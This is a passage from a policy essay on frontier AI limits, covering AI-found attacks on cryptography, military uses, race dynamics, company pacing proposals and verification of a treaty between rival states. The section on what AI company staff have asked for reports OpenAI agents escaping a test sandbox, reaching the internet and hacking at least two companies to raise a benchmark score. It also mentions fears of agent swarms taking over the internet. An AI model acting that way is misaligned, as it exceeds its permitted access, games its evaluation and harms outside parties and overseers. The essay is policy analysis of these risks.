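A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Lin's ruling was still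 in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

The dispute gives mixed evidence about how much the Pentagon needs frontier AI. The Pentagon was willing to give up a leading model that it already used on classified systems, so it evidently thought it could replace that model. But it could do without one frontier developer because there were others. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

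Anthropic's two exceptions would have left the models' abilities intact, whereas a ceiling on the frontier would deny the Pentagon the abilities themselves. But the Pentagon also objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do, and that objection would not apply to a law or treaty.

### Cyber operations

Being first matters in cyber operations. A state whose models find a software flaw first can exploit it until the enemy repairs it, or protect its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaw. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at such work, but in that time an attacker can break into a network and create hidden accounts and other ways back in, which may still work after the original flaw is repaired.

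BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* argues that Anthropic's Mythos models make finding flaws and building attacks cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce experts. An intelligence agency that could previously study only a few important targets could study many. Defenders get the same help, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to those with early access to Mythos, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

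A lead of this kind needs constant renewal. When a software maker repairs a flaw, the repair protects everyone who installs it, including rivals, and shows attackers where the flaw was. A successful attack may also achieve less than its planners hope. In the first hours of its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems to disrupt Ukrainian military communications. Ukraine found other ways to communicate, and Russia's assault on Kyiv failed.

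### The cryptography results of 2026

Among military uses, a short lead could matter most in codebreaking. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma coding machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read the submarines' messages again until December. Allied shipping losses were very heavy that year, though partly because the submarines had begun attacking ships off the poorly defended American coast.

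Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they exchange. The older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built one, but a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if one is built. Governments are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

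In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, approved ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A description of the grid is public, but finding certain points in it without a secret shortcut would take impossibly long.

AI models began to contribute serious cryptographic attacks in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither result affected any system in use.

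On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, containing results that an unreleased research version of Claude had found. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes a new attack for a quantum computer and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is mathematically important but doesn't break the new standards.

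The standards build their lattices from blocks of a fixed size, n. Cryptographers had believed that the cost of an attack rose exponentially with n. The cost of the new attack, for a fixed number of blocks, rises roughly like n raised to the power log n, which is far slower. If n doubles from 256 to 512, and all constants are left out, the two costs change like this:

exponential: 2^256 → 2^512

new attack: 2^64 → 2^81

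The constants matter a great deal in practice. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few to break the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks would need much less computation and are already impractical. Stronger versions of the standards add blocks but keep n at 256, so the attack's slower growth in n does not directly help an attacker. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten a real system. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

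On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Eight technology companies supported the call, and British and Australian agencies also urged a faster switch (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

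This warning concerned a discovery separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new, valid and related to other algorithms. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement that researchers at both companies had found these weaknesses, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). At that point there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in practical use.

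The agencies have not named the weakened algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He may be right, but the NSA's guidance doesn't confirm this. Its advice to remove those curves from classified systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA's existing rules already excluded them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) believes that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

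If the undisclosed discoveries lead to a practical attack, a lead of a few months could provide years of intelligence, because replacing encryption is slow. An executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange and until 2035 to complete the transition. A state that alone knew of a practical weakness could read a rival's messages until the rival switched, as well as any it had recorded earlier, which is a much larger advantage than an army gets from a slightly better drone.

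But this kind of advantage is easy to lose. A new attack is a piece of mathematics, so a rival that learns it doesn't need the model that discovered it. Other governments could tell even from the official warning that there was something to find.

The results also complicate the case for a limit. If every country had stopped building stronger models in 2025, the weaknesses might have stayed hidden for years, and everyone's messages would have been safer in the meantime. But if one country had continued in secret, the others would have kept trusting encryption that it was learning to break. Defenders also get some reassurance when a very strong model attacks a system and fails, but only if the model is at least as good as the enemy's. To provide this reassurance, CIRG asks AI companies to report the systems that resisted their models as well as those that did not.

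### Could a short lead become permanent?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be enough. He compared it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons a generation ahead destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few soldiers.

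The theory depends on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and the leader's models become good enough to make its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has made five years of progress at the old speed.

| How much faster the leader's research becomes | Lead after a 3-month head start | Lead after a 6-month head start |
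|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 1 year |
| 5 times | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 5 years |

The table gives leads in years of progress at the old speed. If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, it is still only six months behind on the calendar. The leader wins permanently only if it can use those six months to stop the follower from catching up, for example by disabling its data centres or its weapons.

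The best evidence that the process has begun is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is still far short of ten times. The table also leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, but Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by training on American models' answers. A government that believed this theory would also have strong reasons to steal the leader's model weights.

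The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent for turning a lead into permanent dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had few at first and was unwilling to start another war to keep its monopoly. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the monopoly and tested its own bomb the next year. People who believe a lead in AI could be decisive can reply that superintelligence would also speed up weapons production, and that a cyberattack doesn't need a factory. They may be right, but no existing system has shown anything close to that ability.

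### Power from wide use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful when thousands of ordinary firms learn to use it. This takes decades and depends on many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

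Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools and mechanical engineering through American industry. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding argues this was because American businesses used computers much more widely.

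These cases are mainly about economic power, which supports military power only in the long run. Ding and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about armies in 2023, using the example of electricity. Electricity gave armies radios, searchlights and better factories over several decades, and no country gained a lasting advantage from a single early invention. Maven fits this account well, since the army corps gained as much from years of practice as from its software.

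AI might spread faster than the technologies Ding studied, which spread slowly because people had to learn to use them. An AI agent might install itself in a company's software and train the staff. Some military advantages also don't require wide use. A few hundred people in one agency can exploit a broken code, even if the rest of the army doesn't use AI. Ding's theory therefore seems to fit drones, logistics and staff work better than codebreaking or cyberattacks.

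### What the two theories imply for a limit

If Ding is right, a limit at the frontier would do little to weaken an army for several years. The army could keep adding existing models to its units, and even a country that accepted the limit alone could become stronger by using AI more widely than its rivals. If the limit stayed fixed, the country would lose more over time. In the short run, Ding's theory also weakens one argument for restricting the frontier, because it suggests that no country is about to gain total dominance by getting there first.

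If a short lead can become permanent, a limit that binds everyone would be extremely valuable, because it would prevent one state from gaining power over all the others. Accepting the limit alone or enforcing it badly would be dangerous, since a rival that cheated for six months might gain a lead that no one could ever close. A limit on the pace of progress that bound everyone would reduce the danger in proportion to the slowdown, so halving the pace would halve the value of a six-month lead. The country in second place would welcome that, but the leader might not.

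So far, most military uses of AI fit Ding's account better. But even a defence minister who gave the other theory only a one in ten chance of being right would hesitate to accept a limit without being able to check that rivals were obeying it, because if the theory were right, the loss would be permanent.

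## Whether companies and rival states will accept the limit

A government might be willing to accept a limit on frontier AI if its rivals obeyed it too, but still refuse because it can't be sure they would. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when this distrust is reasonable.

### When restraint holds between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep to a limit or to race. The scores below are invented. They combine safety with advantage over the other state, and A's score comes first.

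| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B each score 3 if both show restraint, but only 1 if both race, because both then run the risks of hurried development. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state scores a point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.

Inspection can change the result. If inspectors catch a cheat before its lead is worth anything, the other state starts racing too, and both score 1. Let p be the chance that cheating stays hidden long enough to work. Cheating then pays if

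4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) > 3

which is true only when p is above two-thirds. Inspectors could therefore keep both states honest by catching slightly more than one cheat in three. They can afford to miss so many because successful cheating is worth only 4 points here.

| Score for successful cheating | Cheating pays if it stays hidden more often than |
|---|---|
| 2 | It never pays |
| 4 | 67% of the time |
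| 10 | 22% of the time |

In the top row, a lead is worth less than the safety a cheater gives up, which might be true if Ding is right that power comes mostly from using AI widely. In the bottom row, a small lead decides the contest, and inspectors have to catch nearly four in five cheaters.

A state with nothing to gain from cheating may still race because it fears its rival will. With the top-row scores, A does better by keeping the limit as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. But if being left behind would be a disaster, scoring −10 instead of 0, A has to be about 92 per cent sure that B will keep the limit.

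All these scores are based on the assumption that both governments think a race is dangerous. A government that expects to win and thinks the danger is exaggerated might prefer a race to mutual restraint, in which case no inspection scheme would persuade it to sign.

### Why companies might want a common rule

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same idea to AI companies. Suppose two companies each sell $50 billion of AI a year. If one holds back a new model and a fifth of its customers leave, it loses $10 billion a year. If a law makes both wait, neither company's customers can get a better model from the other, and each company loses only the new business a better model would have brought, say $3 billion.

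American cigarette makers had some experience of this in 1971, when a ban on television and radio advertising took effect. They had been advertising largely to keep up with one another. After the ban they spent less on advertising, and their profits rose. (The ban also rid them of the anti-smoking announcements that broadcasters had been running in reply, so it wasn't a pure case.)

The problem is much easier to solve within one country than between two, because a government can fine a company that breaks a common rule. Companies can't easily solve it themselves, since an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. A domestic rule doesn't cover foreign competitors, so the $3 billion loss would grow if customers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model that was nearly as good.

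### What people at the AI companies have asked for

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. According to Axios, he later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

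The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared a week afterwards. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a rival company. They asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for slowing down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). People could therefore sign without thinking that development was already too fast, and signing committed nobody to slow down.

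Amodei went further in his September essay and called for an immediate slowdown. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

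He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to giving evaluators this access, the one step it could take alone.

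According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated they agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these competitors, thought the risks were overblown.

In November, Amodei set out five principles for an American law:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
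2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A new model that was much more capable than earlier ones could not help improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days.
5. The government would have some way to pace the frontier as a whole.

Lifland supports the first three and likes the waiting period, but he disagrees about how to do the pacing. Amodei would hold back models that reach certain capability thresholds until their safety and security improve to match. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes about whether a model is safe enough. A cap would avoid much of that argument because inspectors can count chips, but it would also slow harmless research, and companies would probably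 argue about what counts as research.

### What Anthropic has delayed

Anthropic has also taken some steps on its own. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed the main training stage of its next model from November to at least January. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and more time to work on its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

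Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

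These estimates come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but the general result is believable. Amodei had described six weeks as a substantial sacrifice in a close race. That could be true for Anthropic even if the six weeks made almost no difference to when the world gets dangerous AI, because competitors kept working. Delay was also not the only purpose, and if the extra time prevents the theft of a model's weights, the six weeks may be worth far more than a delay of two or three days.

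Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of training and would have used its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small voluntary delay need not alarm shareholders.

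### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Established companies can afford testers and lawyers, so rules they help write may keep out new competitors. Sacks did not object to a slowdown itself, and told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead if their unreleased models frightened them, since they were the frontier. But he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed replacing product liability with an approval process, and thought the fear of lawsuits already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

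In October Sacks criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat any model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern about the threshold has some merit, because at the chip prices used earlier to cost the MIRI ceiling, a 10^25 FLOP run needs roughly $6 million to $8 million of computing, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The burden on such a company would depend on what the law requires, since it could tolerate a short test but might not be able to support a permanent team of evaluators.

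The charge that Anthropic wants limits to protect its own position seems weaker against a speed limit. A waiting period for the most capable new models slows only the leaders, and a competitor six months behind can use the time to catch up. Such a rule would be an odd way for Anthropic to protect its position, though less odd if the company expected to be overtaken.

Telling companies to slow down on their own also doesn't solve the dilemma. A company that waits alone puts itself at a disadvantage, while the public remains exposed to the models of those that don't wait. Trump raised a similar doubt in a post that Garekar quotes, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. But a common rule wouldn't have to bankrupt anyone, so a company could sincerely want one and also expect to do well under it.

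Amodei argues that AI companies should face both lawsuits and regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that they should pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from being sued. He would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. A company trying to use regulation as a shield would not usually ask for these things. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough, partly because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the largest possible disasters barely affect its calculations. Europe will soon provide some evidence of how much liability can achieve, because from 9 December 2026 its rules treat software as a product whose maker is liable for defects even without negligence.

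In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares some of Sacks's suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks commercial competition is producing the worst possible outcomes, and notes that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed slowing it. He sees this as a reason to take the decision away from the companies, whether or not Amodei is sincere.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

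Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay, telling reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be guardrails, without naming any, but that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he called the fears a hoax. In the table's terms, he seems to score a race that America wins above restraint on both sides, so better inspection alone would not change his mind.

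Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

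The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor might find that a company was careless, but the Accord doesn't require any company to train more slowly.

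Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and the balance of power there will shift after November's midterm elections. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for restrictions, which the public probably supports. An AP-NORC poll in October found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast, but people who think so may not want a limit on training runs. Much of the anger that Superville and Tang describe is about data centres that take farmland and water and push up electricity bills.

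Koonin (2026) argued in June, in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, that such opposition was almost entirely about how people use AI and how much energy it needs. He expected the public to turn against any lasting restraint on development because the losers would include cancer doctors, farmers and teachers as well as technology companies. The October poll is some evidence against the first claim, since its question was about speed. It can't settle the second, because nobody has yet had to give up a treatment because of a limit.

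On the weekend that Trump rejected a slowdown, China's president, Xi Jinping, spoke at a New Delhi summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies and offered developing countries a China-led network for open-source AI, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). The offer is attractive to a country that has just seen Washington cut off foreigners' access to an American model. But sharing models spreads AI capability, and nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded. China might still agree to keep its most dangerous models out of such a network.

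The American and Chinese governments have made some progress in talking to each other. In May, Axios reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two would set up a protocol on AI safety, which he thought possible only because America was ahead. Around Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union opened one in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles nine years later.

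Bessent's remark also suggests why a limit would be hard to negotiate. A deal that froze the present gap would suit the United States much better than China, and Japan eventually withdrew from the naval treaties because it objected to a similar imbalance.

| | Proposed | Promised | Done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A law with five principles, including a 60-to-90-day wait | A 14-day wait after each new frontier model | Admitted embedded evaluators; put off its next main training run |
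| Companies in the Accord | Different rules from different companies | Safety teams and auditors by 31 December | Signed the Accord and agreed dates |
| US government | Possibly a binding version of the Accord | Further work with the companies through the task force | Set deadlines without penalties |
| United States and China | A protocol on AI safety | An incident hotline and more cooperation | No announced limit on either side |

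### Would slowing down at home hand over the lead?

People who disagree about domestic limits often also disagree about how China keeps up. An American slowdown slows Chinese developers too if they mostly copy American work, but it lets them overtake the US if they mostly make their own progress.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, roughly the lead that a Commerce Department analysis found over the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026. If both countries have been advancing at the same speed and the United States then halves its pace or stops, how long its lead lasts depends on how much China's progress slows as well.

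| Share of Chinese progress that depends on America's | Lead lasts if America halves its pace | Lead lasts if America stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 8 months |
| Half | 32 months | 16 months |
| All | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

In the middle row, America advances at half speed. The half of China's progress that depends on America's also slows to half speed, so China advances at three-quarters of its old pace. The gap closes by a quarter of a month every month, so an eight-month lead lasts 32 months.

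Nobody knows the real share. It is unlikely to be zero, because Chinese developers have trained models on American models' answers and everyone learns from published methods, but they have also invented methods of their own and published many of them, so it can't be all. The share would probably fall as a follower gets closer, because it would have less left to copy. But even the top row leaves room for a modest slowdown, since a single delay of 60 to 90 days would use up between a quarter and three-eighths of an eight-month lead.

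Koonin rejects even that. He thinks capable AI is coming whatever any one country does, so it matters a great deal who leads. He calls regulation that slows Western developers without slowing others equally "strategic abdication". He wants American leadership to be a policy goal in its own right.

Anthropic agrees with him about leadership more than one might expect. In a paper on 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI and that America's advantage in computing power gives them a good chance of doing so. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei responds to the danger from China by arguing that America has room for reasonable precautions because it is ahead and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips and has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

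Stopping distillation and slowing American AI development partly work against each other. Without distillation, Chinese developers would find it harder to keep up, which would give America a longer lead to use for safety work. But they would also rely more on their own research, so an American slowdown would slow them less. For someone who wants a short delay, the longer lead probably matters more than this drawback. But a lead of months can't provide a delay of many years, whether or not Chinese developers copy American models.

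That is why Lifland wants a deal with China. He proposes an early American pause partly to convince Beijing that Washington is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, and look for ways to slow China down. The plan shares a weakness with the first table: Beijing could learn more from an American pause than Washington learns from Beijing, and it might use the months to catch up. A short pause with a clear end date would limit that risk.

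### Can rivals check each other?

Koonin's most important objection is that no international agency could check a limit on AI development as the IAEA checks nuclear programmes. Making bomb-grade uranium requires large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find and count, but a data centre that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. The methods are public, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. He concludes that democracies would obey a treaty openly while authoritarian states would treat it as optional. Hsiao notes that Amodei concedes a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be impossible.

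Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters that someone trains on rented computers. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. By 2025, the largest runs had probably used more than 16 times as much. The leading companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in buildings that need their own power supply, whereas Koonin suggests a developer might train one in a bedroom. His argument is therefore strong against a low limit, which would require inspectors to find small clusters, but much weaker against a limit on only the largest runs. It will get stronger as better training methods allow smaller clusters to produce models with dangerous abilities.

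Researchers who think verification is possible would start by tracking chips from the factory, as in the MIRI draft. Satellites and electricity records would help to find large undeclared sites. Whistleblowers and spies would help to find violations that these methods missed, as they did in nuclear arms control.

Inspectors would then have to learn what the declared chips were doing without reading every company's secrets. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. Another idea is to cap the data traffic between small groups of chips. A small group is enough to run a copy of a model for customers, but a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data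 constantly.

They wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a state secretly uses 1 per cent of its declared chips for forbidden training, and inspectors examine chips at random. Their chance of finding at least one offender is

1 − 0.99^(number of chips examined)

Checking a sample of 150 chips gives about a 78 per cent chance of detecting cheating, just high enough that cheating is not worthwhile even when successful cheating scores 10. Checking 300 raises the chance to 95 per cent. These figures hardly change whether the state owns a million chips or ten million.

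This calculation works only for chips that inspectors know about. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, China already has about a million smuggled Nvidia chips, and no foreign government has fully traced them. Hiding 1 per cent of them would leave 10,000 chips outside inspection, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a few months if they were as fast as H100s. Satellites could probably find them if they were all in one building, but a state could spread them across several sites, though training would then be slower. A treaty signed now would therefore begin with great uncertainty about what chips each side had, and this would shrink only as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

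A limit on pace might be the easiest kind for companies to accept, but also among the hardest for rival states to verify. Outsiders could detect a giant training run because it takes a large site and a lot of electricity, but only someone inside a company could confirm that it waited 60 days before letting a new model work on the next one. Embedded evaluators could do so for an American regulator, and perhaps in time for an international one. It is harder to imagine Chinese inspectors at Anthropic, or Americans at a Chinese developer, with access to models that both governments regard as military assets. States might have to settle for a cruder limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs that rises on a fixed schedule.

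Koonin suggests beginning with much narrower agreements that would ban AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons, AI-enabled attacks against the command of nuclear forces, and lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control. His model is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, where a few companies can check for dangerous sequences and legitimate customers lose very little. He also favors supervisors who work with AI companies continuously, as bank examiners do with banks, which is close to what Amodei has asked for. But Koonin would not give them the power to approve or block a model's release, and he expects such supervision to make American companies more accountable without restraining anyone else.
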